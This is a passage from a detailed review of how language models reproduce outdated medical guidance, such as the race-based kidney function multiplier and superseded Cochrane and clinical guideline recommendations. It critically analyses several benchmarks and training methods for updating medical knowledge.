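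Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have corrected answers on subjects where misinformation is well known, which would fit the good answers about brain size. People rating the answers probably took a formula from a kidney textbook for ordinary medicine unless they knew it had changed. The training process is not public, so this remains a guess.

The new kidney formula came out in 2021, close to the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's models at the time, which helps explain the kidney answers. The American Thoracic Society changed its position on lung tests only in the year of the study. Bard could search the web, but it also made mistakes on the kidney and lung questions.

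Five runs per question can show that a bad answer occurs but are too few to estimate how often. An answer that comes up one time in five would be missing from about a third of five-run tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Later tests

A larger test appeared in April 2026. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (White or Black), and asked three models for each patient's eGFR. They then fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

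log eGFR = log *c* + α log min(*S*/κ, 1) + β log max(*S*/κ, 1) + age × log *a* + log *f* [if female] + log *r* [if Black],

so an ordinary linear regression can estimate *r*, the multiplier that a model in effect applied to Black patients.

| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients | Average eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| 2021 formula | none | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
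| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost the same as the 2009 formula's. Claude's is higher and closer to the 1.212 in MDRD, although the version tested came out more than a year after GPT-4's. Gemini hardly adjusted for race. The high averages for GPT-4 and Claude mean that these models were not simply applying either CKD-EPI formula, so a multiplier near 1.159 doesn't prove that their answers were based on the 2009 one.

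The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so the models could not work through a formula in writing. Han and colleagues print three sample answers for a 58-year-old White woman with a creatinine level of 0.8: 81.53, 85.35 and 81.27. To two decimal places, the second answer matches the 2021 formula, the third matches the 2009 formula, and the first matches neither. In a separate experiment on lung function, all three models still adjusted for race.

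These models date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the models released in 2025 and 2026, so it is not known whether current models use the 2021 formula by default. They have had years of newer text to learn from. Many can also run code, which should help with the arithmetic but does not ensure that they use the right formula.

### The old formula as the right answer in a test

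Some researchers still train and score models on the old race multiplier. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 problems, each with a patient note and a correct answer, based on 55 popular medical calculators. One of the calculators is MDRD, with its coefficient for race.

For the 60-year-old man above, MDRD gives about 21.8. Khandekar and colleagues accept laboratory values within 5% of the correct answer, here 20.7 to 22.9. The 2009 formula's 20.8 would pass, but the 19.2 from the formula that US laboratories now use would fail. Failing it is fair if the question asks for MDRD by name, because the user then wants the old calculation.

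It is less fair in an example from *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (Ming, Zhang and Wu, 2026), which uses the same benchmark. The question asks only for the patient's GFR, and the model code that goes with it uses MDRD and multiplies by 1.212 for a Black patient. The example also seems to mix up two people. The note describes a 73-year-old white man, but the code is for a 49-year-old Black man, and its numbers would give about 6.3 instead of the printed 49.677.

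Ming and colleagues trained small open models to write such code, which raised their accuracy on the benchmark by 20 to 30 percentage points. Most of the 55 calculators don't involve race, so the gain comes mostly from better calculation. On the MDRD problems, however, a model scores higher by reproducing the multiplier, and retraining can't remove an outdated rule like this if the new training data presents it as correct.

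### Harm to patients

The formula itself did documented harm, because Evans and thousands of others lost years of waiting time. No published case appears to show a patient harmed by a chatbot's answer about eGFR. Omiye and colleagues write only of potential harm, as do the experts in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). Those experts worried that doctors were starting to use chatbots for everyday tasks such as emailing patients.

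A chatbot's eGFR estimate is unlikely to decide a patient's place on the US transplant list, because laboratories calculate it automatically and the transplant network no longer accepts race-based results. It could cause harm earlier, for example if a Black patient enters the creatinine level from a blood test, gets an estimate that is too high and puts off seeing a kidney specialist.

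## What models recall when medical evidence and guidelines have changed

The race adjustment for kidney function is a single rule that changed at a known time, but two research groups have tested models on hundreds of changes from across medicine. In one test, models often gave answers that newer evidence had overturned. In the other, they usually answered correctly about current guidelines but did badly on questions about earlier ones. The same model can produce both results if it has one preferred answer for a topic and tends to give it whatever year the question is about.

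### Cochrane reviews with a changed verdict

A systematic review collects the studies on a medical question, judges their quality and combines their results. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes such reviews and updates many of them as new studies appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used these reviews to test what models remember. They gathered the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and used GPT-4o mini to turn each one into a question with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

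Most of the reviews were never updated, but 4,379 of them form 1,535 groups, each covering the same question at different dates. The verdict changed in 512 groups, and their questions make up a second set, MedChangeQA. The annotators checked all of its verdicts by hand.

One of the questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011, the reviewers wrote that large, properly randomised studies were still needed, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019, they concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk in children who have already had an infection, and the verdict became "supported". They added that the benefit may be small and that doctors must weigh it against the growth of resistant bacteria. A model that still answers "not enough information" gives an outdated answer, though one only a little more cautious than the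 reviewers' conclusion.

Changes of this kind are the most common. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions and is the latest verdict for 160. In many cases, the outdated verdict is therefore only that the evidence was insufficient, which is less dangerous to repeat than advice that doctors have withdrawn.

### How often models gave the old verdict

Vladika and colleagues put the questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025. The test was closed-book (the models had no documents or search tool). Two of the models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, had extra training on biomedical papers.

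| Model | Answers matching the outdated verdict | Score against outdated verdicts | Score against latest verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 |
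| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 |

(The last column subtracts one score from the other. Vladika and colleagues print −1.5 for BioMistral and +2.9 for OLMo 2, which don't match their own scores.)

A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the outdated one a third of the time, and with 512 questions luck could move that figure by about four percentage points either way. In the first column, only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral are clearly above that range, at five to seven points over a third. Their scores therefore don't show that about 40% of their answers came from outdated knowledge.

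A model's tendency to favor one verdict also affects the figures. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the outdated verdicts and 31% of the latest ones, while one that always answered "supported" would match 30% and 43%. Llama's apparent preference for the latest verdicts could therefore come partly from a tendency to answer "supported".

The scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. For each verdict, precision is the share of the model's answers with that verdict that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with that verdict that the model gets right. Then

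F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the table gives the average over the three verdicts, out of 100. Vladika and colleagues treat a negative difference as a sign that the model is closer to the old verdicts than to the new ones. Six of the eight differences are negative, though most are small. Random guessing would score about 33 against either set of verdicts, and most of the scores are close to that.

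The same models scored 37 to 46 on the full set of 16,501 questions, so their answers do partly reflect Cochrane's conclusions. They may do worse on the questions whose verdicts changed because a verdict is more likely to change when the original evidence was closely balanced.

The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge than their scores. One question was whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies. Mistral answered that they do and cited a 2014 Cochrane review that strongly supported a change in practice. In the 2023 update, the reviewers wanted further large trials before anyone based policy on the evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of the wrong answers and report that references to old studies were the most common explanation.

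Vladika and colleagues sometimes use "outdated" loosely. Llama answered that people with sickle cell disease in malarial regions should not routinely take preventive malaria drugs. They call this answer incorrect and outdated, but the verdict was "not enough information" in 2006 and "supported" in 2019, so the answer matches neither verdict.

Users can't always tell how old the evidence behind an answer is. Cochrane appeared in 783 of Mistral's 16,501 answers, but in only two of GPT-4o's. The word "studies" appeared in 13,493 of GPT-4o's answers, usually with no study named.

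### Older reviews in the training data

On the full set, the models' average score was lower for reviews from each year after 2016 than for those from any earlier year. A knowledge cutoff in 2023 could explain a drop for the last two years but not for the years before them.

To look for another cause, Vladika and colleagues turned to OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training text is public. They used a search engine built for such collections to count how often each review's title appears in Dolma, the training collection of around three trillion tokens. Both the average and the median count fall almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, presumably because people have had more time to cite and discuss the older ones. Guan and colleagues suggested the same explanation for clinical guidelines but had no such count to support it.

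The count has two weaknesses as an explanation for outdated answers. Cochrane usually keeps a review's title when it updates the review, so a title on a web page doesn't show which version the page describes. OLMo 2 also matched the outdated verdicts least often, although it is the only model whose training data is known to mention old reviews frequently. This suggests that frequent mentions alone don't produce outdated answers.

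### Guideline questions that name a year

Guan and colleagues built their test, TempoMed-Bench (May 2026), from clinical guidelines. They found 23,195 likely guideline papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research. A language model then searched each paper for earlier guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic, which gave 3,411 guideline histories. Where the full texts were available, one model extracted recommendations that had changed, and another checked that the old and new versions concerned the same patients and decision.

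They kept 721 changes and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, with the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know" as options. The histories contain some errors. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues reused the histories in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) to test how models apply a revision they have been given, after removing pairs in which the later document did not directly revise the earlier one.

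One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 centimetres, diabetes and a fatty liver. The model has to choose a diagnostic approach under the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity. Under the 2022 guideline, she would not have counted as obese, because obesity was defined as a BMI of 25 or more. Under the 2024 guideline, doctors should confirm excess fat with a second measure, such as the waist, and then look for related illness whatever the BMI. By that standard she has clinical obesity. A doctor who relied on the outdated answer would treat her diabetes and fatty liver as separate problems.

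The table shows six of the 14 models:

| Model | Current | Outdated | Wrong | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 8.98% |
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.10% | 24.97% | 14.75% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.28% | 17.89% | 10.59% | 25.24% | 0.00% |
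| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |

Chance can't explain these results, though it can explain much of the Cochrane test. When GPT-5 didn't pick the current recommendation, it picked the outdated one 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 64% of the time. Choosing at random among the three remaining recommendations, two of which were wrong and had never been current, would have produced the outdated one about a third of the time. The models had probably learned many of the old guidelines, though a recommendation that doctors once followed may also look more plausible than an invented one.

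The order of the answer options may have inflated the scores of some of the smaller models. In the original version of each question, option A is always the current recommendation and option B the outdated one. Guan and colleagues also tested rearranged versions, but some of these still label the current recommendation A or list it first. A model that tends to choose A would therefore score higher than its recall alone would justify.

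### A gradual decline instead of a sharp drop

Models chose the current guideline less often the newer it was. Across questions on guidelines issued from 2008 to 2026, accuracy fell roughly linearly with issue date, with no sharp drop at a model's knowledge cutoff.

The decline before the training cutoff is consistent with fewer texts discussing newer guidelines, but the decline after it needs another explanation because the training data cannot include those guidelines. The data may still include the evidence behind them, since committees base their recommendations on earlier trials and experts often argue for a change well before a committee adopts it. The wording of the options can also reveal the correct answer. In a printed example about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the current recommendation is the longest and most detailed of the four options. A model that can pick the newer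 recommendation from a list might not produce it when a doctor asks an open question.

A model's cutoff date is therefore a poor way to judge which medical answers need checking. The model may know a guideline published two or three years before the cutoff nearly as poorly as one published the month after.

### Questions about past guidance

The as-of date can also lie in the past, for example when someone reviews a treatment decision from 2022. Guan and colleagues tested this by changing only the year in each question to that of the earlier version. For the Korean patient, the right answer then becomes that she is not obese. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what the same model had achieved on the current guideline. GPT-5 went from 79.7% to 37.73%, and GPT-4.1 from 78.1% to 27.35%. (The higher figures differ from those in the table because Guan and colleagues apparently left out invalid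 and "don't know" answers here.)

One suggested explanation is that models lose historical knowledge during training. A model may also still have the old recommendation, but the year in the question may have little effect on its answer. If the year had no effect, the model would choose the outdated option equally often whether the question named the newer or the older year. Calculated the same way, GPT-4.1's share of outdated choices was about 19% with the newer year and 27% with the older one, so the year made little difference. GPT-5's share rose from 17% to 38%, so it could produce the old recommendation in some cases where it didn't do so by default.

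Guan and colleagues also took recommendations that had exactly two versions and asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new version in each year from 2000 to 2026. One statement was that people aged 50 to 74 who had burned coal at home for at least ten years should be offered lung cancer screening, even if they had smoked too little to qualify otherwise. Ideally, a model would agree with the old version until the update and with the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did this in 3.64% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.82%, which would be two cases and one case out of 55. In more than half of cases, MedGemma-4B agreed with both versions in every year.

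These very low figures exaggerate the problem. Each case requires 54 answers, and a model with a random 5% chance of error on each would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time (0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06). Some of the expected answers are also wrong. The outdated guidelines in TempoMed-Bench all date from 2001 or later, so none of them existed in 2000, but a model must still agree with the old recommendation for that year to get a perfect record.

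### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Vladika and colleagues count how often a model gives an old verdict when the latest one is wanted. In TempoMed-Bench, GPT-5 made the equivalent mistake in 15.05% of cases, choosing the outdated option when the question was about the current guideline. It also did poorly on questions about past guidance, where it made the opposite mistake of giving a current answer to a question about an earlier date. A model would make both mistakes if it always preferred the newer recommendation on most topics and the older one on the rest, whatever date the question was about.

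GPT-4o matched the outdated verdict in 39.4% of cases in MedChangeQA and chose the outdated option in 7.59% of cases in TempoMed-Bench. Much of that gap comes from how the tests score cautious answers. In TempoMed-Bench, GPT-4o answered "I don't know" more than a third of the time, and those answers are counted separately. In MedChangeQA, the closest reply is "not enough information", which is the outdated verdict for nearly half of the questions, so a cautious answer often counts as an outdated one.

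The two tests agree on what happens across topics. In both, models did worse when the newest document on a topic was more recent.

### Models released in 2026

The newest large commercial model in either test is GPT-5, from August 2025. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence on later models. It reports results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on MedGUIDE, an older cancer test with multiple-choice questions that follow guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). The NCCN revises its guideline for the most common type of lung cancer four to six times a year. Experts found that only 43.8% of MedGUIDE's questions on that cancer still agree with the latest guideline, compared with 92.2% of its questions on liver cancer.

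A model that followed the current lung cancer guideline exactly would therefore score about 44%. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1%. Even if GPT-5.4 answered every question that is still valid correctly, it must have given the old answer to at least two thirds of the others:

(82.1 − 43.8) / (100 − 43.8) ≈ 0.68.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 50.6%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 12%. The models may have given some of these old answers because they saw MedGUIDE's questions in training, since it came out in 2025, or because the current treatment was not among the options. Some revisions probably also came after the models' training cutoffs. Still, a high score on an old medical test can be a sign of outdated knowledge. Further training on current guidelines lowered a small Qwen model's score on these questions from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on current lung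 cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

The same paper introduces SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 real cases for which a model must give the cancer's stage (how far it has spread) under current rules. A wrong stage can change whether a patient has surgery or radiotherapy. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. An earlier rule would give a different stage in only 2.5% of the cases, so outdated rules can account for very few of these errors.

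A third test, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), scored 38 models on 2,756 cases that patients and doctors had discussed on medical websites since January 2023. Thirty-two of the models did worse on cases from after their cutoff, including some for which guidelines may not have changed. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the earlier cases in training and that medical knowledge may have changed. Giving the models retrieved medical texts recovered much of the loss, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The most common error was failing to apply general knowledge to the particular patient, which caused 35% to 48% of the failures.

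### Letting the model search

Vladika and colleagues tried the simplest form of search, adding the abstract of the first result from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, to the prompt for each of the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed. Scores against the latest verdicts rose for all five models, by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 16.2 for Qwen 2.5, but the best score was only 42.2. They didn't filter the results by date, so the abstract could itself be out of date.

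In agentic search, the model decides what to look for, reads the results and can search again. Guan and colleagues tested two such systems, ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and Biomni, a general research agent for biomedicine:

| Model | Search system | Current guideline | Past guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
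| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.56% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.73% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |

Search changed accuracy by between −3.15 and +14.14 percentage points. It improved answers about past guidance in all four comparisons, but answers about current guidance in only two. Even the best combination answered barely half of the questions about past guidance correctly.

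Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the documents the agent retrieves. Their example is a question about what a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends for follow-up after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour. The agent's search log suggests a simpler cause. A dedicated guideline search returned nothing, a web search found the right guideline, and the agent then opened its PubMed record, which contains only the abstract. The abstract describes who wrote the guideline and why but gives no follow-up schedule, so the agent did not read the recommendation.

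*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, also found modest gains from web search. It tested several of Google's Gemini models against BMJ Best Practice, a reference that doctors consult while working. The researchers compared the US editions from December 2025 and September 2026 and wrote 630 patient scenarios, across 140 topics, about recommendations that had changed. The models had to propose a plan in their own words, and another Gemini model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, graded it. Web search raised the share of fully acceptable plans by 4.6 percentage points on these scenarios, versus an average of 0.8 points on 3,200 general ones. Search is evidently more useful when guidance has just changed, but the models did much better when given the guideline itself.

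Doctors don't always follow the reference work either. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios from the general material, and 50.5% of the plans were fully acceptable. The share rose to 70.0% after the physicians saw an AI's recommendations.

Search worked far better in a test that used new Cochrane reviews. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) contains 65 questions based on 50 reviews published between July and October 2026. For 11 of the questions, the review's conclusion had changed since its previous version. Four open models, all running on a laptop, searched PubMed and a similar European index. Their answers failed 2.3% of the time when they had read the new review and 29.8% of the time when they had never retrieved it. The reviews may also be easier to find for easier questions, so reading the review may not explain the whole difference. A language model graded the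 answers using criteria that Gumus drafted and physicians are still reviewing.

In a second condition, Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews and limited the search to papers that existed when the reviewers searched. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57. The agents were much better at reporting an existing conclusion than at drawing it from the underlying studies.

These results probably differ from Guan and colleagues' in large part because of what the abstracts contain. A Cochrane abstract includes the authors' conclusions, so an agent that reads only the abstract gets the current verdict. For the Spanish tumour guideline, the agent would have had to open the full text, which many medical journals charge for.

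## Clinical answers when the revised guideline is supplied

An agent that stops at a guideline's abstract never reads the recommendation, so its wrong answer may be due to the search rather than the model. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues removed the need to search by putting the relevant passages of the new guideline in the prompt. The best model gave a clinically correct recommendation 91.6% of the time, but it failed to convey an important part of the revision in more than a fifth of its answers.

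### A test built from 1,709 revisions

The ChronoEvo test starts from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled. Zeng and colleagues had the full text of both versions for 379 pairs of guidelines. GPT-5 compared each pair and extracted 1,849 changes in what doctors should do, then checked each change in a separate pass. The 1,709 that passed come from 275 guideline histories. Nearly a third (541) are recommendations that weren't in the earlier guideline. Most of the others change existing advice, such as a dose, a threshold, which patients are eligible or the strength of the recommendation.

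Zeng and colleagues describe three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the clinical topic. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the old recommendation and its year. The full-evidence condition adds passages from the new guideline and an instruction to update the old recommendation. Zeng and colleagues report scores only for full evidence, so the results don't show how much the passages helped compared with the model's memory.

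They do compare the answers with a simpler baseline, which is to repeat the old recommendation unchanged. For each revision, the gain is

*G* = F1(answer, new) − F1(old, new),

where F1 here measures how many words two texts share. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that they studied most closely, had a positive gain on 90.2% of the revisions and an average gain of 0.276. The passages evidently moved its answers towards the new wording, but shared words say little about whether a doctor could safely follow the answer.

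GPT-5 compared each answer with the new recommendation, which the answering model had not seen, on three measures. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the direction or substance of the change. It is clinically correct if it is consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporates the revision if it includes every clinically important part, such as who qualifies, the dose, the threshold and the strength of the advice.

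A revision that Guan and colleagues print from the same collection shows how the measures differ. It concerns people with rectal cancer whose tumour doctors can no longer find after treatment that was meant to prepare them for surgery. Some of them can skip the operation and have regular check-ups instead, which doctors call watch-and-wait. In 2021, a group of Spanish cancer societies declined to recommend this formally and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In 2025, the same societies wrote that doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because outcomes are comparable to those of surgery. The table grades four invented answers:

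| Answer | Recognises the revision | Clinically correct | Incorporates it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watch-and-wait for trials and selected patients | No | No | No |
| Offer watch-and-wait to patients who have had treatment before surgery | Yes | No | No |
| Doctors may consider watch-and-wait after a well-documented complete response | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present watch-and-wait as an option, with outcomes comparable to surgery, after a well-documented complete response | Yes | Yes | Yes |

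The second answer is the dangerous one because it sounds up to date but omits the condition that makes skipping surgery reasonable. The third only weakens "should present" to "may consider", and graders could reasonably disagree about it.

### Scores of 14 models

The table shows seven of the 14 models, all with full evidence:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
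| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which is 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.3 for Qwen3-4B. Some gap was inevitable because full incorporation is a much stricter test. The share of clinically incorrect answers, which matters more to patients, was 8.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.8% for Qwen3-4B. Both figures are high for a task in which the model is given the evidence.

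Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but was clinically correct only 2.8 percentage points more often. MedGemma-27B, which Google trained for medicine, was clinically correct slightly more often than Mistral Small 24B (80.7%), a general model of similar size, and slightly less often than Qwen3-32B.

Two features of the test probably lowered the scores for completeness. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, and models fully incorporated long recommendations less often than short ones. GPT-5 also checked each new recommendation against the whole guideline, not the passages in the prompt, so a model may have lost marks for omitting details that its passages didn't contain.

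### What the incomplete answers got wrong

Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers, but only 5.9% kept guidance that the revision had superseded. On a separate measure, 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new advice, and these may include some of the same answers as the 5.9%. Even without overlap, old guidance would account for at most about a quarter of the incomplete answers. The common errors were leaving out a condition, applying only part of a change, naming the wrong group of patients and getting the strength of the advice wrong.

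The 5.9% figure is slightly low because it includes all the new recommendations, which had no old version to keep. Without them, the figure is about 7%. It was 10.7% when the guideline had changed only the strength or certainty of its advice, and 10.6% when it had extended the advice to more patients. Small changes to something familiar are easy to miss, as also happened with software functions that kept their names but changed a parameter. An answer that gives advice the wrong strength may also be outdated, if "may consider" was the earlier guideline's wording.

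The source of the old advice is also unclear. The prompt contained the old recommendation, so a model could have copied it without having learned it in training. Scores from the closed-book condition would help to distinguish copying from recall.

When the new guideline replaced one recommendation with another, Qwen3-4B recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 41.1%. When the guideline removed a recommendation without replacing it, the model fully incorporated the change in 72.0% of cases. Each group has only about 75 cases, and the differences across all 12 types of change could be due to chance, so this is at most a hint that dropping advice is easier than replacing it.

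### Two physicians check the grading

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so the same error could have affected every stage. Zeng and colleagues therefore asked an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon to grade 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. Fifty of these answers came from types of revision that the researchers had oversampled.

The physicians found that 277 answers recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 (52.0%) incorporated the revision fully. They were stricter than GPT-5, which judged that 57.3% of the same answers incorporated it fully. Of the 144 answers the physicians judged incomplete, 61 were clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out but were consistent with the new guideline.

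The third measure is hard to use as a safety figure on its own because only 42% of the failures in this sample were more than harmless by the physicians' own standard, and a reader who sees only the answer can't easily tell which kind it is. The two graders were also surgeons grading guidelines from across medicine, and they disagreed on clinical correctness in 14% of cases before discussion.

### A prompt that stresses the revision

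If the model processes the new evidence but gives it too little weight, a stronger instruction should help. Zeng and colleagues reran all 1,709 revisions on Qwen3-4B with a prompt instructing it to prioritise the updated guideline over anything outdated or conflicting.

| Result for Qwen3-4B | Standard prompt | Prompt that stresses the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the revision | 90.8% | 91.7% |
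| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Fully incorporated the revision | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The instruction removed more than a quarter of the outdated content, and about 40 more answers were clinically correct. It takes little effort to add, so it is worth including. The change in full incorporation was small enough to be chance, which fits the errors listed above, because telling a model to trust the new guideline doesn't make it include every condition. A prompt that asked for a checklist of patients, doses and exceptions might help more, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test one, and they tried the stronger instruction only on this small model.

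### Training on contrasts

The other option is to change the model so that it no longer starts from the wrong answer. The August 2026 paper *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, from the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare Technology, tests whether the form of the training questions matters when their medical content stays the same.

The researchers built the training data in three steps:

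1. They took current recommendations from the NCCN's 2026 cancer guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B whether each was correct.
2. When the model rejected one, they asked it for its own alternative and for an explanation of the difference.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned each recommendation, alternative and explanation into questions about a patient.

The "old" side of each contrast is therefore the model's own answer, with no requirement that it come from an earlier guideline. Some of these answers were probably outdated, and others were probably never right. The distinction may not matter to a hospital that wants correct answers, but it affects what the results can show about outdated ones.

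The same 2,530 patient cases appeared in four formats: short answers, fill-in-the-blank, multiple selection and extended matching. In an extended matching question, the model must match each of several related cases to the right entry in a shared list of possible treatments or diagnoses. The list includes current recommendations and the model's own wrong alternatives. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each format by adding a small set of new weights, then compared the copies with two retrieval methods and two methods that edit the weights directly.

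The main test was SEER-Bench, the set of cancer staging cases. An explanation counted as correct only if the stage was correct too. HealthBench Professional, a test based on doctors' real conversations with chatbots, showed whether the model had lost other abilities.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and explanation | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
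| Trained on extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Trained on short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Trained on multiple selection | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Trained on fill-in-the-blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Simple retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| CARE (retrieval) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE (editing) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

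Editing did the most damage to knowledge it was not meant to change, and editing code models had a similar effect. Retrieval did surprisingly badly, but the simple version gave a very small model only the three best-matching passages, so the result is weak evidence against retrieval in general. With a larger model, Qwen3-14B, extended matching raised the score from 58.7% to 67.8%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 scored without such training.

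Extended matching had a built-in advantage because each question contained 2.7 cases on average, so the model saw every case more than once. The researchers controlled for this by giving the other formats 6,882 questions instead of 2,530. The best of these formats reached 63.4%, still below extended matching's 64.8%, although this took about 2.7 times as much training text. When the researchers grouped unrelated cases under one list, extended matching fell to 62.5%. Both results support their explanation that the model learns more when it has to tell similar cases apart.

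Very little of the model's 7.2-point improvement on SEER-Bench seems to have come from replacing outdated knowledge. Nearly all of it came from cases where the old and new rules agree. On the 2.5% of cases (about 50) that an earlier rule would stage differently, the unchanged model was right 56% of the time and the one trained on extended matching 62%, a difference of about three cases. The training made the model better at staging cancer, but SEER-Bench can hardly show whether it stopped the model from using old rules. The fall in the model's score on old lung cancer questions, whose answers are now mostly out of date, is more direct evidence that the training removed some old answers.

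Training on changes could also teach a model to change its answer whenever a guideline is revised, even when the old answer is still correct. One of the paper's cases is a 43-year-old man with cirrhosis who was treated for liver cancer two years earlier and whose latest scan and blood test are clear. The NCCN has revised its definition of who is at high risk, but his next step is the same as before, a repeat of both tests in six months. Training on extended matching raised the score on older liver cancer questions, most of which are still valid, from 63.1% to 82.1%, so it doesn't seem to have made the model change too many answers here.

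### Outdated staging and treatment

The same paper describes three ways outdated cancer guidance could harm a patient. These are illustrations based on real guidelines, not recorded answers from a model.

In the staging example, a patient has a 3.5-centimetre lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, but no further. The staging manual that applied through 2024 classed this as stage IIIA, for which drug treatment followed by surgery was an expected option. The edition that took effect on 1 January 2025 distinguishes spread to one group of nodes from spread to several. It classes this patient's cancer as stage IIIB, for which the usual treatment is chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. A model that applied the old manual could steer the patient towards an operation that may not help.

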